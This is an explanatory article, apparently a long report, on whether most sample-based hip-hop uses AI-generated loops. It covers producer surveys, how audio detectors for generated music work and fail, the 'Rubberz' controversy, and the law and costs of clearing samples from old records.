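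LANDR, which sells automated mastering and samples, surveyed 1,241 of its users in the autumn of 2025. LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) reports that 87% used AI somewhere in their work and 29% used song generators. The Ari's Take article *New Study Reveals 87% of Producers Already Use AI Tools*, written in partnership with LANDR, reports that only 16% to 18% had generated vocals, instrumentals or beats for an existing arrangement, and 13% had used AI to produce a whole song. A producer who samples two bars from a complete generated song could belong in either group.

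The share of people who use AI at all ranges from 32% to 87%, depending mostly on whom a company asked and what it counted. The share who generate musical parts varies less, from about 10% to 29%. All these surveys are a little older than Guru's remark, and use may have risen quickly since. In LANDR's survey, 69% said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier. But Ditto Music found that 48% of musicians used AI in May 2025, down from nearly 60% two years before, according to the Dallas Observer. Ditto's definition of AI use included artwork.

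### What would have to be true of hip-hop

These surveys count people, but Guru was talking about songs. If *u* is the share of sample-based hip-hop producers who use generators, *f* is the share of those producers' songs with a generated main loop, and every producer releases the same number of songs, then the share of all sample-based hip-hop songs with a generated main loop is *u* × *f*.

Suppose hip-hop producers resembled the Sonarworks respondents, so that *u* was 21%, the share who used composition tools. If these AI users generated the main loop of every song they released, and all producers released equally many songs, 21% of songs would have AI-generated main loops. To exceed half, the AI users would have to release nearly four times as many songs each as other producers (0.79 ÷ 0.21 = 3.8). With Tracklib's 10%, they would have to release more than nine times as many. AI does make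 people faster, so its users probably release somewhat more songs, but even a fourfold difference combined with total reliance on AI is unlikely.

More realistically, Guru's figure would hold if three-quarters of sample-based producers used generators in more than two-thirds of their songs. Generated loops would then be the normal method in the genre, even though they remain a minority practice in music production as a whole.

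That could be true without showing up in the Sonarworks results. If 60 of the 1,194 respondents made sample-based hip-hop and 45 of them used composition tools, the other 1,134 would include about 205 of the survey's roughly 250 users of such tools, or 18%. The overall figure of 21% would therefore be about the same whether or not hip-hop was an extreme exception.

There are some reasons to expect sample-based hip-hop to be an exception. Its producers already work with short passages of other people's audio, so a generated loop fits their method better than it fits a rock band's. It also saves them more, because they don't have to clear a sample. But the Tracklib survey reached many producers who work this way and found few who generated anything. On present evidence, it looks unlikely that more than half of released songs had a generated main loop, at least when these companies ran their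 surveys. A majority would be much less surprising among unreleased beats or within some groups of young producers.

### Concealment, small circles and suspicion

Producers may not have answered the surveys truthfully. Bova (2025), in *‘You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It’*, reported that an earlier Sonarworks study found that many producers used AI secretly. In the later survey, only 6% said they would prefer to conceal their use. But an older survey by the studio company Pirate found that over half of musicians would hide it, according to Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results*.

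The difference may partly come from the answer options. Sonarworks let people choose "situational disclosure", which means disclosing AI use if someone asks. In a business where hardly anyone asks, a producer could follow that policy for years without telling anyone.

Artists who hide AI use from listeners also have less reason to lie in a survey, where an honest answer carries little risk. If half of Tracklib's respondents generated parts of their songs and only 10% said so, four in five of those who did it must have concealed it. Some concealment is likely, but that much would be surprising. Public statements are less reliable than survey answers because a career may depend on them. Anyone relying on Fenix Flexin's first response about "RUBBERZ", which Johri and Rivera describe, would have misclassified the song.

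Personal experience can lead people to overestimate or underestimate how common AI is. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, said that AI was "ubiquitous" in pop, R&B and some kinds of hip-hop, and that every producer and songwriter he had worked with was using it. Ari Herstand, a Los Angeles musician who writes about the business, calls this "patently false". He replies in *AI Music Is An Abomination* that the studio he had been in the week before didn't use AI, and neither did many of the songwriters and producers he had spoken to. Both could be describing their own circles accurately, since people tend to work with others who share their methods, and those who dislike AI may avoid sessions that use it. Guru, too, could be describing only his own circle.

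An insider who judges by ear can also misjudge how many loops are AI-generated, even if he spots most of them. Suppose 30% of loops are generated, and an engineer correctly suspects 90% of those but also wrongly suspects 35% of the real ones. He will suspect 27% of all loops correctly and 24.5% wrongly, and conclude that just over half are AI-generated. Real loops outnumber generated ones, so even a moderate rate of false suspicion adds a lot to his estimate. A less suspicious engineer who missed most generated loops would underestimate the share. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell two AI songs from one real song. Guru is a far better trained listener, but nobody has published a test of how well engineers can identify an AI-generated two-bar loop.

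### A study that would settle it

A decisive study would begin by defining the fraction as the share of sample-based hip-hop songs, released in the United States in one calendar year, whose main loop came from a music generator. The researchers would need a list of all hip-hop released that year, which streaming services and distributors could supply. Requiring a minimum of perhaps 1,000 streams would remove most of the spam. They would then draw songs at random from both major-label and independent releases, taking at most one song per producer so that a few prolific people couldn't dominate the result. If they also recorded each song's streams, they could calculate several versions of the fraction from the same data.

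Deciding which songs are sample-based is hard because a database would leave out the generated loops, and listeners would disagree about disguised ones. The best method is probably to ask each producer whether the track began with a finished passage of audio or with parts that someone wrote for it.

Next, the researchers would ask to see the session file, the working project in the producer's audio software, which usually contains the loop as it was before anyone cut it up. The file may not show where the loop came from, but most sources leave evidence that the researchers can check. A producer who sampled an old record can name it, and the researchers can compare it with the loop. Someone who used a loop library will have a download history, and hired musicians can confirm that they played. If the loop was generated, the producer's account with the AI service should contain the original.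 Audio detectors could help with doubtful cases, but they also make errors.

The researchers would have to be independent of the labels and promise to publish only totals, because a leaked admission could endanger a release or a contract. For producers who refuse to show files, an interview can offer stronger protection. The producer tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and truthfully answers whether the song has a generated loop if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether any single "yes" is an admission, but researchers can still estimate the overall share from the total. If 30% of songs have a generated loop, about 65% of producers will say yes, and if 50% do, about 75% will.

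It takes surprisingly few songs to tell 50% from 30%. Suppose the researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when the true share is 30%, and a 10% risk of missing it when the true share is 50%. The standard multipliers for those risks are 1.96 and 1.28, and the number of songs is

n = [1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7) + 1.28 × √(0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)²

= (0.898 + 0.640)² ÷ 0.04

≈ 59.1, or 60 songs after rounding up.

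With the coin method, the researchers would have to tell 75% from 65%, which takes 222 songs by the same formula. Testing whether the share is literally "more than half" could take far more. If the true share were 55%, they would need about 1,050 songs to show with the same confidence that it was above 50%.

Refusals are a bigger problem than a small sample. Suppose the researchers choose 100 songs, 40 producers refuse to take part, and 18 of the other 60 (30%) turn out to have used an AI-generated loop. The share for all 100 songs could then be anywhere from 18%, if none of the refusers used AI, to 58%, if all of them did, so Guru could still be right. Producers with something to hide are the most likely to refuse, and approaching more producers would not help if the same proportion refused.

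## Telling whether a record contains a generated sample

The surest way to find out where a sample came from is to ask the producer and look at the session file. The other checks are for when the producer refuses, doesn't know or isn't believed, and most of them can either prove that a sample was generated or rule it out, but not both.

### The session file and the old record

If musicians played the sample, the session file should contain separate recordings of each instrument, including false starts and unused takes. A single stereo file with no history means the producer imported the loop from somewhere else. Even an honest producer may not know how the loop was made, because someone who bought it has only the seller's word for its origin. Metro Boomin, for example, sampled "BBL Drizzy" without realising that the music was AI-generated. Whoever is checking then has to ask the seller for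 the original session file.

A session file can also be misleading. If a producer generates a loop with AI and pays a guitarist to replay it, the file will show a real performance of AI-generated music.

The next check is to look for an old recording that matches. If the loop, restored to its original speed, matches a passage on a 1972 record down to the breaths and the slightly late snare, the sample came from that record. A similar tune is not enough, since musicians can replay a song and a generator can imitate one. The record's age needs checking too, because anyone can upload generated soul to a streaming service under an invented band name and a 1970s date. A vinyl copy, or a catalogue entry from before about 2022, rules that out. Finding no match, like finding no database entry, is very weak evidence that the sample was generated.

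### Listening for faults

Some generated music contains parts that people could not have played. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) reports guitar parts with notes beyond the instrument's range, piano passages with more than ten notes at once, and wind parts with no time to breathe. Generated vocals sometimes contained syllables that fit the rhythm but meant nothing, such as "da-lon sa-vah". The study also extracted the chords from 30 generated rock songs, and most were far from the genre's usual patterns. In one song, a sequence in C sharp minor moved from D major to E flat major where a listener would expect a return to the home chord.

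These faults are weaker evidence in a hip-hop sample. Speeding up a real guitar recording can push it above the guitar's range, two keyboard players can hold more than ten notes, and producers chop real singing into nonsense on purpose. Unusual chords are common in soul, and a two-bar loop may contain only two chords. The Suno songs in the study also came from versions 2 to 3.5, which are now old. A careful listener can find reasons to ask where a loop came from, but a loop without faults could be either recorded or generated.

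Many rap records open with a producer tag, a short spoken phrase that identifies the producer, but a familiar tag doesn't prove that a recording is real. Scienceline's *AI music is more common* (2025) reported that a Suno user typed in the words of the duo Take a Daytrip's tag and got back audio that closely resembled the real one.

### The traces that audio decoders leave

Detection software mostly relies on traces that people don't notice, left by the decoder, the last stage of a music generator. The decoder turns the generator's compressed code into sound in several steps, each of which increases the number of values per second. In a common design, a step that multiplies the rate by *k* puts *k* − 1 zeros after every value and then smooths the result with a short filter.

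The zeros cause the trace. Take the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, which is constant and so contains no vibration. With three zeros after each value it becomes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and so on, which is a regular pulse. In the frequency spectrum, which shows how much energy a sound has at each pitch, such a pulse appears as a row of narrow peaks. If the values arrive at a rate of *f* per second, the peaks are at

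0, *f*, 2*f*, … up to ⌊*k*/2⌋ × *f*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A step that takes in 6,000 values per second and multiplies the rate by eight therefore leaves peaks at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz.

Researchers at Deezer proved this in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). In practice, the smoothing filter has too few settings to remove all the peaks, and each later step copies the remaining peaks again. The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on its training music. A soul ballad and a techno track from the same generator therefore have peaks in the same places.

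Deezer's method averages the spectrum over time, which blurs the music because notes change while the peaks stay at the same frequencies. It then subtracts the smooth background, keeps what rises above it between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz, and applies a simple statistical formula to decide whether the pattern matches a known generator. The method was over 99% accurate in several tests, including on Suno and Udio. Deezer's head of research told TechRadar that the company had found it didn't need "a big AI" for the job, and that it first put a detector into use in September 2023. Other detectors are neural networks that learn cues from labelled examples, and those cues are harder to identify.

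### How often detectors are wrong

Very high accuracy figures usually come from testing a detector on unaltered files from generators it was trained on. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) passed 25,000 real tracks through nine decoder settings and trained a network to tell the originals from the copies with 99.8% accuracy. When they shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, the network detected only 1% to 3% of the copies from the two most modern types of decoder. It also failed almost completely on types of decoder it had not been trained on. In both cases it classified nearly everything as human, so a "human" result from such a detector may only mean that the producer changed the pitch or used a generator the detector was not trained on.

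Hip-hop producers make such changes all the time for musical reasons. They speed up soul vocals, and some lower the sampling rate to get the gritty sound of 1980s samplers. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, *The AI music arms race*, in which lowering the sampling rate alone reversed the detection result for a large share of AI tracks.

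Dugelay and colleagues also found a good way to handle changes of speed. Playing a track 1.35 times as fast multiplies the frequency of every peak by 1.35. On a logarithmic scale, that moves the pattern sideways without changing its shape, so software can slide a reference pattern along until it fits. Their published scores imply that the new detector caught about 98% of Suno tracks at speeds from 0.7 to 1.4 times normal, against about 60% for Deezer's earlier method. Both had been trained on altered tracks. The new detector also estimated the speed change almost exactly. But when the researchers changed the pitch without changing the length, which producers do just as often, the detector caught only about 16% at its normal setting.

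*MUSEBENCH* compared 11 detectors on 361,166 tracks. The table gives results for five of the detectors, as percentages. The third and fourth columns are for generated tracks saved as MP3s or changed in pitch and speed, and the last is for human music uploaded before 2010.

| Detector | Missed, unaltered | Missed after MP3 | Missed after pitch and speed change | Old human music wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
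| Deezer's frequency method | 2.8 | 12.3 | 93.6 | 5.6 |
| AST (neural network) | 0.0 | 24.9 | 4.2 | 20.2 |
| ViT (neural network) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.9 | 59.3 |
| ResNet18 (neural network) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 71.6 |
| Ircam Amplify (commercial) | 28.9 | 63.6 | 42.1 | Not tested |

The last column matters most for retro samples, because genuine ones usually come from old records. ResNet18 scored almost perfectly in the main test but flagged nearly three-quarters of the older human music as AI-generated. It had probably learned some difference between the two sets of training files that had little to do with AI. Someone who used it to check real soul records might wrongly conclude that most of them were AI-generated.

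In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) found similar variation in accuracy in a smaller test of 562 tracks. The public version of Deezer's method, which is research code rather than the system the company runs, caught 62% of the generated tracks and wrongly flagged 7% of the real ones. It caught 97% of one set of Suno tracks but only 33% of a mixed set from other sources. Its false alarm rate ranged from 2% on music from a free archive to 21% on web recordings that Oh chose because they were hard to classify. Oh's own detector, ArtifactNet, did best, catching 87% of the generated tracks and wrongly flagging 3% of the real ones, but Oh also designed the test.

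### Why a loop under human vocals and drums is harder

All those figures are for tracks made entirely by a generator. In a rap song, the generated loop may be mixed with a real voice, programmed drums and a bass line. The decoder's peaks are still there, but the other sounds cover them.

Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, measured this with 240 songs for which they had the separate parts. They passed some parts through a decoder, left the others alone, and mixed them in every combination. They then calculated what share of the sound energy had come through the decoder:

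AI energy share = energy of the generated parts ÷ energy of all parts.

A part's energy is the square of its average amplitude. If the vocals, drums and bass each have an amplitude of 1 and the generated loop has 0.7, the loop's share of the energy is 0.49 ÷ 3.49, or 14%. A standard detector that was over 99% accurate on complete tracks typically scored mixes about 0.05 out of 1 when the generated share was below half, so it would have classified this song as human-made. The score is also a poor guide to how much of a song is generated, because it stayed almost flat as the share grew and then rose steeply. A model that the researchers trained to estimate the share was off by only about eight percentage points on average.

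Detection depends on which instruments are generated as well as how loud they are. In that study, drums and guitar carried strong traces, while vocals and bass carried much weaker ones. This helps explain a result in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026), where a detector flagged 98.7% of songs with a real singer over a generated backing but only 55% of songs with a generated singer over a real backing. The generated backings included drums, which fill the high frequencies where the detector looks for peaks. A hip-hop producer usually throws away the generated drums and programs new ones, which puts human-made sound in that range. If the producer also filters the treble out of the loop to make it sound old, few peaks may remain.

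When Rigaud and colleagues separated songs into stems and tested each one, the detector wrongly flagged 94.7% of the real vocals that had been mixed with a generated backing, because the separation software had spread traces of the backing into the vocal stem. They got better results by testing the whole mix in two-second pieces and using the stems only to work out which part was loudest at each moment. That cut the false alarms on real vocals to 26%, which is still far too many to support an accusation. Separation programs can also contain the same kind of decoding steps as generators, so a real soul record that a producer has taken apart with one might conceivably set off a detector, though this didn't happen in the example the researchers examined closely.

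Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin (2026), in *A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection*, extended the idea to more instruments. Their system maps the times and frequencies at which a song appears synthetic, then compares that map with where each instrument is active. It worked well on vocals and drums and fairly well on guitar, but was no better than guessing on bass. Like the other two studies of mixed songs, this one used real performances passed through a single decoder instead of output from Suno or Udio, so the system's accuracy on commercial songs is unknown. The system also assumes that each stem is wholly real or wholly generated.

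A rap song is therefore best tested where the loop plays alone, often in the first few bars. A short clip is less of a problem than a crowded mix. Rigaud and colleagues found that a detector trained on ten-second clips missed 0.3% of the generated ones, and one trained on one-second clips missed 3.1%, with false alarms on 2% of the real ones. None of those clips had been altered in pitch or speed.

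### From flagged songs to the true share

A detector that is too unreliable for judging a single song can still help estimate the share of songs with a generated main loop, as long as its error rates are known. Suppose researchers run a detector with a 62% hit rate and a 7% false-alarm rate, as in Oh's test, on 1,000 sample-based songs, half of which have a generated loop. It will flag 310 of the 500 songs with generated loops and 35 of the other 500, or 345 in all. Someone who published the raw figure would report 34.5% and conclude that Young Guru was wrong.

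If only 100 of the 1,000 songs had a generated loop, the detector would flag 62 of them and 63 of the other 900. The raw figure would be 12.5% when the true share is 10%, and about half of the flagged songs would have no generated loop. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when the true share is below about 16% and too low when it is above that.

The correction follows from the same arithmetic. If *p* is the true share, *h* the hit rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the flagged share *q* is

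*q* = *h* × *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* − *a*) ÷ (*h* − *a*).

In the first example, this is (0.345 − 0.07) ÷ (0.62 − 0.07) = 0.275 ÷ 0.55, which gives back the 50%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The formula is accurate only if both error rates are. If the false-alarm rate on these songs were 2%, the lowest that Oh found, the same 345 flagged songs would mean a true share of 54%. At 21%, the highest, they would mean 33%. The same results could therefore support Guru's claim or count against it, depending on which real music the researchers used to test the detector. If the hit rate were 33% instead of 62%, the formula would give an impossible 106%, a sign that the assumed rates are wrong. The correction also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 songs, a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the flagged share becomes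 more than 5 points on the true share.

Researchers would need to measure both rates on finished rap songs in which the loops had been pitched, filtered and combined with drums in the usual ways, and whose loops they had already traced through session files. No published study has done that. Until one does, any percentage that comes from running a detector over hip-hop releases is close to meaningless, whichever side it seems to support.

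One flagged song proves little. With the same detector, 90% of the flagged songs in the first example really have a generated loop, but only half of those in the second do. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a false alarm can do lasting harm to a musician's finances and reputation, and say that a person should review the evidence before anyone acts on a score.

### Asking the generator's maker

The company behind a generator can sometimes identify its own output more reliably than a general detector can. It can add a watermark, an inaudible pattern that its software can find later, as Google does with SynthID. According to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, SynthID works only on material made with Google's AI, and people have built tools that they say remove the mark. A company can also train a detector on its own output. The makers of Treblo, an AI music generator, released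 one in the summer of 2026, and AInauten's *Sure seems like Fenix Flexin used AI music generator Treblo* reports that the company puts the detector's false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000.

A positive result from a company's detector is strong evidence that its generator made the audio, if the stated error rate is right. It doesn't show who generated the audio or whether the artist knew about it. A negative result rules out only that company's generator, so a suspicious soul loop might need checking with Suno, Udio and several others. Those companies may not have a public detector or may not want to expose paying customers.

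### The "Rubberz" dispute

"Rubberz" by Fenix Flexin, of the Los Angeles rap group Shoreline Mafia, prompted Treblo to release its detector. The song is synth-pop and isn't sample-based, so it isn't evidence for Guru's figure, but it shows how a dispute over AI in a hit record gets resolved. Nearly every check played a part in resolving it.

Listeners suspected that Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" was AI-generated before it came out, because he sang in a British accent over 1980s-style synthesizers in the clips he had posted. When an interviewer asked him on June 2, 2026, whether it was AI, he said he could understand why people thought so and that his father had played such music at home. He did not deny it, which Stereogum took as a bad sign in *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026). The song, produced by Purps on the Beat, came out on June 5. Four days later, Fenix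 Flexin answered doubters on Instagram: "No sirrrrrrr, recorded same as all music I do!" He said the only differences were Auto-Tune, reverb and his "fake uk accent", according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI*. He had told XXL in January that he planned to change his sound, which could be an innocent explanation for the new style.

People argued for weeks over whether Fenix Flexin had used AI to make a song that was climbing the charts. It was at No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 when the producer Medasin posted a video arguing that it came from Treblo, a program that turns lyrics and a description of a style into a finished song. He had asked Treblo for something similar and got lyrics that also mentioned heavy diamond chains and a face seen in a drink. He called it "a mathematical impossibility" that Fenix Flexin had not used the program, which was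 an overstatement because diamonds and champagne are common in rap lyrics. The rapper and his producer still denied using AI, and Fenix Flexin said he had freestyled the words, according to Harding's *Rapper Insists He ‘Freestyled’ Hit Song. Critics Claim It’s AI Slop*.

Treblo's new detector rated the song "very likely Treblo", which was much better evidence than the lyrics. If the detector catches nine in ten Treblo songs and the company's false-alarm rate is right, a positive result would raise an initial 1% chance that the song contained Treblo audio to about 99%. However, Treblo supplied that rate itself and gained from the attention. Its co-founder Ryan Tremblay said it was "exciting" that someone had apparently used the model to find a sound that millions of people liked.

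Fenix Flexin also released the song's stems to show that he had recorded it himself. Medasin thought they showed the opposite. *One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With AI* (Catlin, 2026) reports that he pointed out there were four stems (vocals, instruments, bass and drums), the same four that stem-separation software produces from a finished song. He also said that layers of the rapper's real voice had been added underneath to make the generated song look authentic. Four stems alone are not conclusive, because a producer who had lost the original session could split up a finished mix in the same way. But they could not prove that Fenix Flexin had recorded the song himself either. He would have needed the session itself, with the unprocessed vocal takes and the separate synthesizer parts.

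By August 7 he had partly conceded that he used AI. "Never said I didn't use AI," he told a fan on Instagram, adding that it had "nun to do with the recording process". He also wrote, "I didn't even know what da app was till we mixed it," and said there was nothing wrong with using new technology as a tool. This confirms that AI had some part in the song, but not which sounds it produced or who used the app. It is also hard to reconcile with his answer in June, when he replied "No sir" to a question about AI.

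"Rubberz" was easier to investigate than a generated soul loop would be. Millions of people had heard the song, a voice they knew had changed completely, a rival producer was willing to spend days on it, and the generator's maker had a reason to help. A two-bar guitar loop on an album track would probably attract none of that attention.

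## Clearing a sample from an old record, and who loses when it is replaced

A producer who samples a 1973 soul record needs permission from the owners of two copyrights and usually pays for both, but may pay only the AI company for a generated loop. How much the old record's owners and musicians lose when a producer uses the generated loop instead depends on whether the producer would otherwise have bought a licence, what it would have cost, and who would have shared the money.

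### How clearance became routine

Labels cleared some samples in the 1980s but had no settled way of doing it. According to The Ringer, Tommy Boy Records considered releasing a sound collage by the duo Double Dee and Steinski and asked them for a list of their sources, which ran to 45 or 50 titles. Tommy Boy got through three or four, dropped the plan, and eventually gave copies away as promotional records.

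*Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (1991) frightened the industry. The rapper Biz Markie had built a track on Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 hit "Alone Again (Naturally)", using three of its words and about 20 seconds of the recording. Biz Markie's lawyers had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, for consent, but the album came out without it. Judge Kevin Duffy, whose opinion begins with "Thou shalt not steal", granted an injunction and asked federal prosecutors to consider criminal charges. Within two weeks Biz Markie and Warner had agreed to pay O'Sullivan a "substantial" sum, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

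*Grand Upright* is a weak precedent. The defendants admitted the sampling and argued mainly about who owned the copyrights, so Duffy never considered how much of a record someone may take. Warner already had a clearance department before the case, but the case made skipping clearance look dangerous. The law firm CLL's *All Samples Cleared*, which shares its title with Biz Markie's next album, recounts how licensing replaced the earlier habit of using samples freely.

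The expense also led many producers to turn to synthesizers. Thes One, of the Los Angeles group People Under the Stairs, told The Ringer that it created a "class system" in which stars like P. Diddy could clear anything, while smaller acts had to make records with no samples.

The next dispute was over very small samples. In 2001 Bridgeport Music and three related companies sued about 800 defendants over samples in rap records, and the court split the complaint into 476 cases. In one, *Bridgeport v. Dimension Films*, the makers of "100 Miles and Runnin'" had copied two seconds of guitar from Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", lowered the pitch and looped it. The trial judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that even someone who knew the work of Funkadelic's leader, George Clinton, would not recognise the sample. In 2005 the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan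 reversed that decision, and Judge Ralph Guy wrote that artists must get a licence or not sample.

Guy relied on a sentence in the copyright statute that allows anyone to imitate a recording if the new one consists "entirely" of independently made sounds. He concluded that this permission does not cover a new recording that contains any part of the old one, however small. Charles Cronin, in a commentary published with the opinion, calls this conclusion "startlingly bold" and argues that neither the statute's history nor the court's policy arguments support it. Cronin also notes that Guy, after a rehearing, left the trial court free to consider fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying.

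The appeals court for California and the other western states disagreed with *Bridgeport* in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016). Madonna's producer had allegedly taken a 0.23-second burst of horns from a disco record for "Vogue", raised it by half a step and added effects. Judge Susan Graber's majority opinion held that copying is too trivial to infringe if an average audience would not recognise the source. It found a logical error in *Bridgeport*, because a rule that imitations are always allowed doesn't make every copy illegal. Judge Barry Silverman, dissenting, compared sampling to theft, where taking only a little is no defence. He added that Congress had not overturned *Bridgeport* in the eleven years since it was decided.

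The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, so a practice that is legal in California may be infringement in Tennessee, according to Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone* (2026). The difference matters little for a typical soul loop, because two bars at 90 beats per minute last 5.3 seconds, and anyone who knows the old record will probably recognise the loop if it plays alone at the start of the song.

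A very simple loop might infringe the master recording but not the composition. In an earlier case that Graber discusses, the same court excused the Beastie Boys for looping a six-second passage of three sung notes over a held flute note, because listeners would not have recognised the composer's contribution. Few producers would want to test that distinction in court, and they normally clear both.

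### The procedure

To clear a sample, the producer first writes down the old song's title, writers, label and publisher, and exactly which seconds the new track uses. The next step in *How to Clear a Sample*, a guide by the entertainment lawyer Fowlkes (2026), is to find the owners. The label on the record may no longer exist. Fowlkes gives the example of a Toni Braxton song on LaFace, a defunct label whose parent company is Sony, so the request goes to Sony.

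The composition usually has more owners than the recording, and all of them have to agree to the sample. ASCAP and BMI, which collect performance royalties for songwriters, have public databases that list writers and publishers. The Braxton song has four writers, with 28% of the shares through ASCAP and 72% through BMI.

A record that itself contains samples is harder to clear than a 1973 soul record, which contains none. The Houston rapper Monaleo's "Beating Down Yo Block" reuses a song by Yungstar, which sampled Kris Kross, who had sampled the Notorious B.I.G., who had sampled Isaac Hayes's version of "Walk On By". The Ringer reported that Monaleo therefore shares her songwriting credit with Burt Bacharach, among others.

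Owners usually want to hear the new track before they quote a price. Tracklib's *Sample Clearance Demystified* (2025) advises sending a demo or the finished song, but warns producers not to play it in a DJ set or live stream before they have permission. The parties then negotiate an upfront payment, a royalty on the new master recording and a share of the new composition. Fowlkes advises getting everything in writing before release, because an email thread does not count as a licence.

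Many producers hire an agent to clear samples. DMG Clearances, which works for Drake and Kendrick Lamar, charges $350 per copyright to find the owners and negotiate, and another $500 to complete the paperwork. Clearing both the recording and the composition therefore costs $1,700, before any payment to the owners. If the song is already out, the first stage costs $550 per copyright, according to DMG Clearances' *Sample Services*.

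An owner can refuse permission. If only the label refuses, the producer can have musicians replay the passage. If the publisher refuses, the producer has to find another loop, because a replay uses the same composition. Failing to find an owner has the same effect as a refusal, since nobody else can grant the licence. This is a risk with old soul, much of which came out on small labels that soon closed. Fowlkes warns that missing, unregistered and dead songwriters can make a clearance very difficult.

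Even when a rights holder agrees to a sample, clearing it may take months, as it did for the City Girls' "Twerkulator". Fans who heard a clip online may have lost interest by then.

Some artists release a song first and negotiate afterwards, which weakens their position if it becomes a hit. Sting reportedly took 85% of the publishing income from Juice WRLD's "Lucid Dreams", which reused his "Shape of My Heart". But the owners of a famous song can ask for nearly everything whether the negotiation happens before or after release. Steely Dan asked for $115,000 and all of the publishing in return for the "Black Cow" sample in a 1997 rap hit, and the rappers who wrote the words are not credited as songwriters. Fowlkes tells both stories and doubts that any sample is worth that much.

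### One deal in numbers

Suppose an independent rapper who owns her recordings samples two bars from an obscure 1973 soul record. Fowlkes expects a fee of $2,000 to $10,000 for each copyright, plus 3% to 10% of the new master recording's income and up to half of the new composition. He gives these as examples, not averages. Orphiq's *Sample Clearance*, a guide from a company that sells services to musicians, puts the fee for each licence at $2,000 to more than $25,000.

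The rapper agrees to pay $5,000 for each copyright, 5% of the master recording's income and 40% of the composition's. She also hires an agent at DMG's rates. Before the song can come out, she pays

$5,000 + $5,000 + $1,700 = $11,700.

The song then gets 4 million streams. Assume that each million earns $4,000 for the master recording and $1,000 for the composition. These are round numbers, and actual rates vary by service and country. The recording has earned $16,000 and the composition $4,000, so the old record's owners receive another

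5% × $16,000 + 40% × $4,000 = $800 + $1,600 = $2,400.

The sample has cost her $14,100 out of $20,000, so she keeps $5,900. (If the $5,000 fees were advances against royalties, the owners would get nothing more yet, and she would keep $8,300.) She earns $4,400 per million streams after royalties, so she needed about 2.7 million streams, far more than most independent songs ever get, to recover what she paid before release.

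Of the $14,100, $5,800 goes to the old record label and $6,600 to the publisher. How much they pass on to the singer and songwriter depends on contracts that may be fifty years old, and nobody publishes a typical split. The table compares two possibilities. In the better case, the label gives the featured singer half of its sample income and the publisher gives the songwriter half. In the worse case, the label keeps the singer's share because the singer still owes it money from the 1970s, and the songwriter sold all rights to the song long ago.

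| Who receives it | Better contracts | Worse contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Old record label | $2,500 | $5,800 |
| Featured singer | $2,900 | $0 |
| Fund for session musicians | $400 | $0 |
| Publisher | $3,300 | $6,600 |
| Songwriter | $3,300 | $0 |
| Clearance agent | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| **Total** | **$14,100** | **$14,100** |

The $400 comes from a union agreement described in the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026). When a label grants a license to sample a recording made under that agreement, it pays a musicians' fund $400 for the first sample and $250 for each additional one, unless the new song earns more than $25,000. If the old session wasn't under the agreement, the label owes the fund nothing, as in the last column.

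Session players are therefore the most likely to earn little or nothing when their playing is sampled. A bassist may have invented the line that producers want to loop, but without a songwriting credit he has no share of the composition, and he normally has no share of the master recording either. According to the American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026), labels pay a small percentage of their sales and streaming income into union funds, but this money does not go directly to the players on a particular track. The union tells musicians to list song titles on their session reports because the titles help determine who may be owed money later. Motown's house band went uncredited on most of the label's 1960s hits, so it can be hard to establish who played on some soul records.

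Backing singers and arrangers are often in a similar position. A featured singer who didn't write the song depends entirely on the record contract. Even songwriters can miss out, because some sold their rights just before they became valuable. Thes One recalled that when record collectors on a message board identified an obscure sample, reissue label owners would sometimes find the original artist, buy the publishing rights for a little cash, and then threaten to sue the producer. In such cases, most of the money from the sample went to somebody who had nothing to do with the music.

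### The same song with a replay or a generated loop

The rapper could instead have hired a leader and three other musicians to replay the two bars. The union minimum for a three-hour session is $488.29 per player and double that for the leader, so the wages are 5 × $488.29 = $2,441. Pension contributions of 14.09% add $344, and health contributions of $30 per person add $120. The total is $2,905 for the band, plus an assumed $1,000 for the studio and an engineer. A singer would cost at least another $316 at the 2026 rates of SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents session singers.

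She still has to clear the composition on the same terms as before, but she doesn't have to clear the master recording. With a generated loop, she doesn't need clearance or a band, as long as the loop doesn't infringe anyone's rights. Rancic notes that Suno's Pro plan includes commercial rights, and the table is based on the assumption that she pays $10 for one month.

| Who receives it | Cleared sample | Replay | Generated loop |
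|---|---|---|---|
| Old record label and featured singer | $5,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Fund for session musicians | $400 | $0 | $0 |
| Publisher and songwriter | $6,600 | $6,600 | $0 |
| Newly hired musicians, with benefits | $0 | $2,905 | $0 |
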